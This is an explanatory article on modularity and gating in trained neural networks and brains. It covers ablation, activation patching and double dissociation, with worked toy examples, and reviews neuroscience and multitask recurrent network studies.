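# Modularity and gating of computation in trained neural networks

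## What modularity and gating mean, and how they are tested

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that do different work. One signal gates another when it determines whether, or how strongly, the other affects later computation. Both ideas bear on how one trained network manages many tasks. A language model translates, adds and recalls capital cities with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The network may form a representation of the task early in its computation, and this representation may select the later parts that do the work, roughly as neuroscientists have described brains with specialized regions. Alternatively, the same parts may work on every task, and the task may only change what they do. Both arrangements can produce identical outputs, so researchers have to intervene on the network's internal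 computation to tell which one it uses.

### How recurrent networks and transformers compute

The smallest part of either kind of network is a unit, or neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another, tanh, maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Units that work in parallel form a layer, and the layer's activity at one moment is a vector, or list of numbers.

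In a recurrent network a layer feeds back into itself. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, use a plain version. With the biases merged into one term b, the state of such a layer at time step t is

h(t) = tanh( W_in · x + W_rec · h(t−1) + b )

where x is the input, h(t−1) is the layer's state one step before, and W_in and W_rec are tables of weights. The same weights apply at every step, so "earlier" and "later" in a recurrent network are points in time.

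In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, "earlier" and "later" mostly refer to positions in a stack of layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation that follows in terms of a residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its output back to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, and a final matrix of weights turns the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

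An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. A head computes a "value" vector for every token, mixes these vectors according to a set of attention weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the receiving position. It computes the attention weights separately, by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving token with a "key" vector at each possible source. An MLP layer acts on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron's activity determines how much of one particular vector the layer adds to the stream.

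The residual stream makes it hard to say what counts as a "part" of a transformer. Any layer can use whatever any earlier layer added to the stream, so the wiring doesn't isolate components from later layers. The stream also has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A part may be a head or an MLP neuron, but it may also be a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activity that need not line up with individual units.

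### Wiring, function and Fodor's modules

A network is structurally modular when its parts have dense connections inside and sparse connections to one another, whatever the parts do. The usual measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall inside the proposed groups minus the share expected if the connections were random but each unit kept its number of connections. A part is functionally specialized when it matters causally for one kind of task much more than for others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats functional specialization as a matter of degree and calls a system "modular" only when the specialization is very pronounced. A module is then a functionally specialized part, whether or not its wiring also sets it apart.

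One might expect the two properties to go together. Béna and Goodman built a small network to see whether they do. It had two recurrent sub-networks of 100 units each, fully connected inside, with a fraction p of the possible connections running between them. Each sub-network received an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network had to return one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were alike in being odd or even. Each half therefore needed a single bit from the other half and could otherwise concentrate on its own digit. For this layout the measure of structural modularity works out as

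Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of ½ as the connections between the halves vanish.

The halves specialized only when very few connections joined them. On two of three measures, specialization began to rise above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections in place. On the third, it grew substantially only from about Q = 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which would count as strongly modular wiring, there was little or none. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) repeated the exercise with modules of 25 units and added a test that silenced one module. Specialization was again weak at Q above 0.4. It grew when units and connections were scarce, and it shrank when the two digits tended to match, because each digit then helped predict the other. These are toy networks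 on a made-up task, so the thresholds will not apply to other systems, but it is probably true more generally that visible clusters in a wiring diagram don't prove that the clusters do different jobs.

Philosophers of mind have a stricter idea of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine features that Jerry Fodor listed in 1983, among them speed, a restricted subject matter, mandatory operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently pointed arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought perception and language worked like this but general reasoning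 did not, because anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe.

A component can be fully specialized without being encapsulated. For example, a set of neurons could matter only for arithmetic and still take in information from all over the network. Gating is also hard to reconcile with Fodor's mandatory operation, under which the right stimulus switches a system on and the system runs to completion. If a task signal can switch a part off while the stimulus stays the same, the part's operation is not mandatory. Later theorists loosened the concept of modularity. Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) bases modularity entirely on functional specialization, which is the version researchers can test by damaging a trained network.

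### Gating with two ordinary units

It is tempting to picture a gate as a dedicated switch. A network doesn't need one. Take an input x between 0 and 5 and a context signal c that is either 1 or 0, and give both to two ReLU units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(x + 10c − 10)
- unit 2 = ReLU(2x − 10c)

The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. When x is 3 and c is 1, unit 1 computes ReLU(3) = 3 and unit 2 computes ReLU(−4) = 0, so the output is 3. When x is 3 and c is 0, unit 1 computes ReLU(−7) = 0 and unit 2 computes ReLU(6) = 6, so the output is 6. Over the whole range of x, the network returns x when c is 1 and 2x when c is 0, and at most one unit is active at a time.

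The context signal is added like any other input. It acts as a gate because it is large enough to push one unit's sum below zero, where ReLU is flat and changes in x no longer affect the unit's output. Without the ReLUs, c cancels out and the network's output is 3x − 10 in both contexts. This kind of gate works only for inputs where the context signal is large enough to keep the unit's sum below zero. At x = 6 with c = 1, for example, unit 2 becomes active and the network's output is 8 instead of 6.

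Both units receive the same two inputs and feed the same output, so the wiring doesn't separate them. Yet each is perfectly specialized for one context. Béna and Goodman found the reverse in their moderately clustered networks.

A transformer's MLP neurons can gate in this way, and its attention heads can gate in another. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can separate which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves. The attention weight multiplies the value vector, so a weight near zero blocks the information and a larger one lets it through. Anything that influences the query or the key can therefore gate the value. Experiments must determine whether a representation of the task ever does this.

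### Three claims and a rival

The idea that a network selects which parts to use based on the task combines three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for all three.

1. The representation claim: the network represents the task. Some internal activity differs according to the task while the data stay the same.
2. The control claim: this representation causally changes later computation.
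3. The separate-parts claim: the change consists in using different parts.

The representation claim is easy to establish. A language model receives its task as words in the prompt, so activity at those words will differ between tasks, and a classifier trained on the activity will tell the tasks apart. This does not show whether later layers use the difference. If the two-unit network had a spare unit that copied c but had no outgoing connections, a classifier trained on that unit's activity would do just as well.

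The control claim can hold even if the separate-parts claim is false, because a network can use the same parts differently in different contexts. For example, a single unit that multiplies x by 2 − c returns x when c is 1 and 2x when c is 0. A network can also mix shared and separate parts. For x between 0 and 5, the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 10c) gives the same outputs as the single unit, but its first unit is active in both contexts and its second contributes only when c is 0. Observing inputs and outputs in this range therefore cannot distinguish either network from the switched pair.

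### Ablation

Researchers ablate a component, removing or neutralizing its activity, to see what fails. They use ablation to find and check a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its performance on a task. The simplest version sets the activity to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for most components, and they regard the component's average activity as a slightly more principled replacement. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) collects evidence that results depend on the replacement value, the measure of performance and the distribution from which the replacements come.

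A drop in performance after ablation shows that the network normally relies on the component, but not what it relies on it for. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model has to recognize that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these abilities could make the answer wrong. Removing components also lowers performance somewhat simply because the network has fewer of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, control for this by comparing each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

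If removing a component causes no drop in performance, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the component was doing nothing. Some networks contain backup attention heads, which become active when the head that normally does the job is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining drop was still visible, but it was smaller than the missing head's contribution.

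### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. One runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's saved activity pasted over its own, and watches whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Running through the components one by one gives a map of where the landmark makes a difference. (Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which estimates all these effects from gradients.)

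The method suits the control claim because the experimenter chooses what differs between the prompts. The Louvre example changes the data but keeps the task the same. Heimersheim and Nanda also give a pair of prompts about the Colosseum in which only the request changes, from the city it is in to the country. Patching between these two prompts finds the components that determine which attribute the model recalls. If pasting in one vector changes the answer from Rome to Italy, activity that carried the request has changed what the later layers did with the same landmark.

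The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a component C needs signals from both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but if both are corrupted, restoring A alone does nothing. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized model, where redundancy means that a part can flip a decision when patched in although no single ablation flips it.

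Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the gap between the two directions into a formula, and it doubles as something close to a formal test for gating. Call the component M and everything that bypasses it B. Run the model four times: with both clean, with only M clean, with only B clean, and with both corrupted. The interaction is

INT = Y(both clean) − Y(only M clean) − Y(only B clean) + Y(both corrupted)

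where Y is the output. In the two-unit network, let M carry c and let B carry x. Take c = 1 and x = 4 as the clean run, and c = 0 and x = 2 as the corrupted one. The four outputs are 4, 2, 8 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 8 + 4 = −2. Had the context merely added something to the output, the four terms would have cancelled. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that they always cancel when the later computation is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant.

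If c gates x, some choice of runs must give a nonzero interaction, but a nonzero interaction does not prove that c gates x. The formula is symmetrical, so it cannot be used to tell which signal is the gate, and backup heads also produce interactions. In real models, the effect is large enough to change conclusions. One study scored attention heads once by corrupting them and once by restoring them. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differed by one word, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996). On a task that required identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model. In the smaller GPT-2, corrupting all 144 heads hurt performance on that task less than corrupting only the 26 heads of its known circuit.

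Even a clear patching result can mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a subspace can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, which the model does not ordinarily use for the feature in question. In such cases, patching shows that a vector can control the computation, but not whether it normally does.

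### Double dissociation

Neither method alone can show whether a network uses separate parts for different tasks. For this, researchers borrow the double dissociation from neuropsychology, in which damage to part A impairs task A but not task B, and damage to part B impairs task B but not task A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case from the human brain, where damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity and complain that researchers often test only for selectivity, which means that a unit is more active during one task. Selectivity is not enough because a unit can be active during a task that does not depend on it.

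The three small networks show what the standard adds. For x = 3, each should return 3 when c is 1 and 6 when c is 0.

| Network | Part removed | Output, c = 1 | Output, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched pair | Unit 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Switched pair | Unit 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared unit with helper | Shared unit | 0 | 3 |
| Shared unit with helper | Helper | 3 | 3 |
| Single scaled unit | The unit | 0 | 0 |

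Only the switched pair gives a double dissociation. In the mixed network, removing the shared unit shows that both contexts depend on it. Removing only the helper makes one context fail and leaves the other working, which could wrongly suggest that each context has its own units.

Critics have long objected that inferring modules from a double dissociation is circular, because the inference treats the system as a set of modules from the start. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites studies in which distributed networks without strongly separable components still produce double dissociations, and Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single-lesion studies can be biased. These objections apply most strongly to conclusions about anatomy, since a double dissociation does not show whether the wiring separates the two parts. It does come close to measuring functional specialization directly, because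 functional specialization is a claim about what damage does. In an artificial network, researchers can also repeat the lesions thousands of times with random controls.

A missing double dissociation is harder to read, because the experimenter may have cut the network in the wrong places. The division may run along directions that no single unit marks out, as Saha and colleagues argue, or it may be finer than the parts removed. Li and Subramani show how much the second possibility matters. They extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five language models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and ablated each task's circuit while testing all the tasks. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, removing a task's own circuit cost it on average only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than removing another task's. With single MLP neurons as the parts,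 the difference was 29.4 points. (A second method of finding circuits gave 5.4 and 26.8.)

The same models thus seem to rely more on shared parts at the level of heads and blocks, but on separate parts at the level of neurons. The neuron result is weakened, though, because much of what looked like a task's private set of neurons changed from one example of the task to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with almost 89% for heads and blocks.

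## How brains separate functions and select among them

Most of the vocabulary for describing modularity in trained networks comes from neuroscience, as does the idea of a task signal that switches on specialized parts. Research on people shows that some brain regions matter mainly for one kind of task. Research on how a task changes an animal's response to the same stimulus relies mostly on electrode recordings in monkeys and rodents, and it suggests that much of the selection among functions happens inside regions that take part in every task.

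### Regions with a narrow job

The face area is a standard example of a brain region specialized for one function. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen. In 12 of them, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to faces than to common objects. This showed that the patch was selective for faces, but not that it played a causal role in perceiving them. Josef Parvizi and colleagues provided some causal evidence in 2012 by passing current through electrodes over face-selective cortex in a patient with epilepsy. The patient reported that faces became distorted, while objects changed much less. Damage in this part of the brain can leave people unable to recognize faces but still able to recognize objects. After a head injury, a man known as C.K.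 could recognize faces but had trouble recognizing objects. Together these cases form a double dissociation, although accidental injuries are too irregular to tie it to one small patch of cortex.

The language network is larger. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* mapped it separately in each person by finding regions whose activity rose and fell together. The network mapped this way responded much more to meaningful sentences than to sentences of nonwords, while networks right next to it showed little response or even a decrease. Patients again provide the causal evidence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large left-hemisphere lesions who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom, but could still do arithmetic, including calculations in which the order of the numbers or the placing of brackets changes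 the answer.

Another network responds when people think about what others believe, an ability called theory of mind. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher found that a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story require readers to track something that no longer matches the world, so the difference probably comes from the beliefs. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region on the right side of the brain. Subjects then judged people more leniently for failed attempts to harm someone, which suggests that they gave less weight to intention.

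The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active during many kinds of difficult task, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients with brain lesions and found that damage to this network, but not damage elsewhere, predicted how much fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) a patient had lost. The network is thus specialized, in that it matters much more for some tasks than for others, but unusually, those tasks have little in common apart from being hard.

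In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) use these networks as a template for studying language models. They stress that virtually every neurotypical brain has the same broad divisions. The location of these divisions can vary, though. Some people process language mainly on the right side with no apparent impairment, and people who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal abilities. The division of labour therefore seems more stable than its location in the brain.

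### One region, many jobs

In his 2010 theory of neural reuse, Michael Anderson argued that the multiple-demand network's behaviour is more typical than exceptional. Most brain regions become active in tasks from many different domains. Anderson concluded that a region usually performs some operation more basic than a whole task, and that tasks differ mainly in which regions they combine. He also expected recently evolved abilities such as language to use more widely scattered regions than older abilities do, since evolution could build them from parts that already existed in many places.

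Imaging studies of activity across tasks can't settle this, because each measurement averages over many neurons, and two tasks could activate the same spot but use different cells. Recordings from single neurons avoid that problem, but until recently they covered only a few regions at a time, usually ones researchers already suspected were involved.

In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report the largest attempt so far to fill in the rest. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, trained 139 mice on the same task across 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials. The researchers sampled 279 brain areas with 699 insertions of a needle-like probe and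 isolated 75,708 neurons well enough to analyse.

The brain represented some variables more widely than others. Only about 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on when the analysis held the mouse's choice and other variables constant, and the share was no more than about 10% even in visual cortex. The activity of 4% of neurons varied with the mouse's upcoming choice, with the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum and weaker ones across much of the cortex. The researchers could decode how fast the wheel was turning from activity in 163 of 201 areas. They could also decode from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received a reward, though licking may account for much of this reward signal.

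Meshulam and colleagues' conclusion that their data rule out models in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour seems too strong. The recordings show where the brain represents the choice, not which regions contribute to it. Their paper cites experiments in which silencing regions that track evidence for a decision did not substantially change behaviour, though other regions may have taken over. The map does show that activity alone is not enough to identify specialization, since by that standard nearly the whole mouse brain would be specialized for turning a wheel.

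### Bias signals and gates

A brain with specialized regions still needs a way to choose among them. In 2001 Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that this is the main function of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. In their account, it maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal or rule. This pattern biases other regions by strengthening one of several existing pathways that compete with each other, but it doesn't carry out the task itself.

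Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word GREEN in red ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading is the stronger habit, so without the task signal people would read the word instead. The task signal acts as the same kind of gate as in the two-unit network. It adds input to the units of the colour-naming pathway, which moves them from a flat part of their response curve to a steep part, where changes in ink colour change their output.

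The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work more like a dedicated switch. Their output neurons fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex. Certain neurons in the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, suppress those output neurons when active, which releases the thalamus and opens its loop with the cortex. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank built models in which such loops determine when the prefrontal cortex takes in new information and when it keeps what it already has. Dopamine signals about reward train the gate. In these models the gate is physically separate from the information it controls, whereas Miller and Cohen's bias comes from the same region that stores the rule.

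### Judging motion or colour from the same dots

Both kinds of gate could block the irrelevant part of a stimulus before it reaches the regions that make the decision. Many studies of attention suggest that the brain does something like this in its sensory areas. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, tested the idea on two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw a patch of moving red and green dots, and the strength of the motion and of the colour varied independently from trial to trial. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the more common colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Across 163,187 trials for monkey A and 123,550 for monkey F, each animal's choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the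 other.

The researchers recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps to select eye movements. Individual neurons were hard to interpret because they tended to respond to motion, colour, context and the upcoming choice all at once. Mante and colleagues therefore treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and used regression to find the direction in that space that went with each of the four variables. (They recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions, so the population is one that they assembled from averages.)

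Population activity moved about as far along the motion direction when the monkey was judging colour as when it was judging motion. If the brain filtered out irrelevant motion early, this movement should have occurred only when the monkey was judging motion. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further than relevant motion of medium strength, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the relevant motion had a large effect. Irrelevant signals were somewhat weaker overall, but apparently not by enough to explain why they had so little effect on the choice.

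The directions also stayed nearly the same in both contexts. This counts against two other schemes in which, when motion matters, the brain turns either the motion signal towards the choice direction or the choice direction towards the motion signal. In monkey F, however, the colour signal looked much like the choice signal, as early filtering would predict, and the researchers could neither accept nor reject that explanation. Their evidence against a simple early filter therefore comes from motion in two animals and colour in one.

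They trained a recurrent network on a similar task to see how selection could work without a filter. The network received a motion signal, a colour signal and a context signal, and training specified only the correct answer at the end of each trial. The trained network's activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, but its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the stimulus, whereas the monkeys' faded earlier. The researchers could examine every unit and connection in the network, which they could not do in a monkey's brain.

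When no dots were present, the network's activity could stay at any point along a line, and it returned to the line if pushed off. Such a line attractor can store a running total because the position along the line does not change until new evidence arrives. The network had one line for each of the two contexts, both running in the choice direction. The contexts differed in how the activity returned to the line after a push.

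A system with two variables is enough to show why this matters. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it, and suppose that they change over time as

dx/dt = c · y

dy/dt = −y

where c is 1 if the task is to judge motion and −1 if the task is to judge colour. While y shrinks to zero, x changes by c times the starting value of y. Let a pulse of motion push the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and let a pulse of colour push it to (1, −1). Both pulses move x by the same amount at first. In the motion task, the motion pulse ends up at x = 1 + 1 = 2, and the colour pulse at x = 1 − 1 = 0. In the colour task it is the other way round.

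More generally, a pulse i eventually shifts the activity along the line by s · i, the sum of the products of matching entries. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. In the example, s is (1, c). In the trained network, s lined up with the relevant input and was at right angles to the irrelevant one, so irrelevant evidence entered the network and moved the activity but caused no lasting shift along the line. The context signal changed s by moving the activity to a different part of the space, where the same connections had different effects because the units are nonlinear. The control claim holds here, but the explanation does not require separate sets of units for motion and colour.

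### More than one mechanism fits

A trained network that resembles the recordings shows only that monkeys could select in this way. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted simpler models to responses from monkey prefrontal cortex and found two mechanisms that fit the data equally well. Context changed the recurrent dynamics in one and subtly changed the inputs in the other.

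In the two-variable system, a subtle change to the input could be enough. If c is 10 in both tasks, the dynamics never change. A motion pulse of (1, 0.1) then ends at x = 2, and a pulse of (1, −0.1) ends at x = 0. Both pulses push x equally far at first, but only the first affects the decision. They are so similar that an experimenter with noisy recordings could easily mistake them for the same input. Selection might therefore happen upstream of the prefrontal cortex after all. The 2013 evidence is much stronger against a filter that blocks the irrelevant feature than against one that slightly alters it.

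Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, put these alternatives into one formula. Write R for the context in which a feature is relevant and I for the one in which it is irrelevant. The difference between its effects on the choice is

s_R · i_R − s_I · i_I = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where a bar marks the average of the two contexts and Δ the difference between them. The first term on the right measures how much a change in the input contributes, and the second how much a change in the recurrent dynamics contributes. Pagan and colleagues divide the first term again, into changes along the choice direction and changes at right angles to it. Every network that solves the task with a line attractor must use some mixture of these three mechanisms, provided the choice direction is the same in both contexts (an assumption they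 also show how to relax).

In a test of the theory, rats heard a rapid series of sounds and had to judge either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low. Recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats again showed that information about the irrelevant feature reached the frontal cortex. Silencing one of the recorded regions in three rats impaired their performance, so in this case the region did contribute to the task. But rats that performed equally well seemed to use considerably different mixtures of mechanisms.

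Standard training by gradient descent produced artificial networks in only one part of the range of solutions that fit the data. This limits the use of trained networks to explain brains, because researchers may find one workable mechanism in a network and miss that some animals rely on another.

### Subspaces shared between tasks

The monkeys in Mante's experiment always answered in the same way, so only the relevant feature changed. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, varied the feature and the response separately to see whether the brain builds tasks from reusable pieces. Their two monkeys saw coloured shapes and performed three tasks:

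| Task | Feature to judge | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 thus combines the judgment from C2 with the response from S1. Once the monkey was doing well enough, the task changed without a cue, and the monkey had to discover the new task from rewards.

The researchers trained classifiers to read the colour category from neural activity during one task and tested them on another. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, where they recorded from 480 neurons, a classifier trained on C2 also worked on C1, even though the monkeys responded in different directions in the two tasks. A classifier for the response also transferred between S1 and C1. During C1, colour information appeared in the subspace shared with C2, followed about 63 milliseconds later by response information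 in the subspace shared with S1. On individual trials, the colour information predicted this response information but not activity for the response directions used in C2.

This is good evidence for shared pieces, but mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Colour representations carried over less well in the frontal eye field, the parietal cortex and the inferior temporal cortex (a high-level visual area), and not significantly in the striatum. Response representations carried over in every region. *Cognitive Control*, a review, offers some support for the prefrontal result. It describes experiments in which people followed instructions that combined familiar rules in new ways. Classifiers could recognize the component rules from prefrontal activity, even in combinations the person had never performed.

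Tafazoli and colleagues also found indirect evidence of gating. Before each stimulus appeared, they used prefrontal activity to estimate which task the monkey believed was in effect. When a block of C1 followed blocks of S1 and then C2, this estimate favoured C1 in 42% of cases at trial 40 and 54% at trial 110. Over the same trials, a classifier's accuracy for colour in the shared subspace rose from 64% to 69%, while its accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, which is about chance. A stronger representation of the task before the stimulus was associated with a stronger representation of colour after it. These changes are small, and the link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the monkey's belief directly to see whether the colour signal followed, as one can in a trained network by patching.

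Their result also partly conflicts with Mante's. Prefrontal signals for irrelevant features were nearly as strong as those for relevant ones in Mante's experiment, but clearly weaker in Tafazoli's. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant features. The tasks may explain the difference, since Mante's monkeys had to accumulate noisy evidence with an explicit cue, while Tafazoli's had to sort clear stimuli into categories without one. The inferior temporal cortex in Tafazoli's monkeys did not show the same task-dependent weakening, so the suppression seems to happen after high-level visual processing, later than an early filter would act.

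### How one region can send out only part of its activity

Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, found that neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys hold what the animal remembers in one subspace of their activity and the movement it is preparing in another, nearly independent one. The same population carries both signals, but a downstream region that controls movement needs the movement signal without interference from the memory signal.

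The connections between regions can solve this. Suppose a receiving neuron adds the activity of one sending neuron and subtracts the activity of another. Its input stays the same if both senders increase by the same amount, but changes if one increases and the other decreases. Similarly, with thousands of neurons, the receiving area responds to some combinations of activity and not to others. The combinations it responds to make up a communication subspace.

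João Semedo and colleagues found evidence for such subspaces in 2019 by recording from two neighbouring visual areas of macaques, V1 and V2. Only a few patterns of activity in V1 helped to predict fluctuations in V2, fewer than were needed to predict the activity of other V1 neurons. The patterns that predicted V2 activity were also not the dominant patterns in V1. These findings fit the idea well, but they don't prove that V1 causes the shared activity in V2.

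A communication subspace consists of the directions in one brain region's activity that affect the next region. It would let a brain gate information without changing the anatomy of the connections, which stays fixed on the timescale of a task. The first region would send information by shifting its activity into the subspace and withhold it by keeping the activity in the remaining directions.

### What is still in dispute

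Most neuroscientists accept that damage to some brain regions impairs one ability much more than others, and that other regions serve many tasks. They disagree mostly about how fine the specialization is and which parts count as units. This can be hard to settle, as research on language shows. *Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke* describes the puzzle that nearly every language task activates the same regions, yet damage to different regions causes very different deficits. Imaging and lesion studies therefore seem to support different answers about whether the network is one system or several.

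To resolve the puzzle, *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* proposes a core language network that handles both speech and writing and sits between the sensory regions and the widely scattered regions that store word meanings. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, put more weight on the interactions between regions, including the white matter that connects distant ones, and argue that no single cortical area can account for language. Both proposals could be right at different scales, because the network as a whole may be highly specialized even if none of its parts has a linguistic function of its own. Similarly, the language models Li and Subramani studied looked shared at the level of heads and more divided at the level of neurons.

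## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

Training an animal on a laboratory task takes so long that most experiments use only one, and Tafazoli and colleagues taught their monkeys just three. A recurrent network can learn twenty tasks together, and researchers can then measure and damage every unit in it. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained such networks to see how one circuit divides its work. Yang explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) that they originally wanted to understand why the brain has several areas. Their intuition was that performing many tasks requires specialization.

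### Twenty tasks and a rule input

Yang's standard network had 256 recurrent units, and any unit could connect to any other. It received a fixation signal, which meant "hold still" while it was on, and stimuli in two channels, each of which could show directions on a circle. It also received a rule input with one unit for each of the 20 tasks, and only the current task's unit was on. The network's output was a direction, like that of an eye movement.

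In the Go task, the network had to respond towards the stimulus, and in the Anti task, directly away from it. In DM1, the first of several decision-making tasks, the network saw two stimuli in the first channel and had to respond towards the stronger one. Other tasks added a delay, or required the network to ignore one channel or to judge whether two stimuli matched. The researchers mixed all the tasks at random during training, and the network learned all of them well.

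The representation claim holds here by design, because the researchers gave the network a signal identifying the task. The experiment tests how the network learns to use that signal when its wiring doesn't favor a division into parts.

### Clusters of units

To measure how much a unit takes part in a task, Yang and colleagues computed its task variance, the variance of its activity across the different stimuli in that task. For two tasks A and B, they then compared the unit's task variances, TV(A) and TV(B), with a measure called fractional task variance:

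FTV = ( TV(A) − TV(B) ) / ( TV(A) + TV(B) )

A unit that responds to the stimuli only in task A scores 1, a unit that responds only in task B scores −1, and a unit whose activity varies equally in both scores 0. The measure leaves out units that encode only the rule, because their activity is the same for every stimulus in a task and so their task variance is zero.

In an example network, the units fell into about 15 clusters, each with high task variance in its own subset of tasks. High task variance shows that a cluster is selective for a task, not that the task depends on it, so the researchers lesioned the clusters one by one and tested the network on all 20 tasks after each lesion. One cluster mattered mainly for the Anti tasks, and two others mattered for decisions about stimuli in the first and second channel respectively. Another served both the ordinary decision tasks and the versions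 with a delay. The clusters therefore seemed to specialize in operations that several tasks share rather than in whole tasks, much as Michael Anderson proposed for brain regions.

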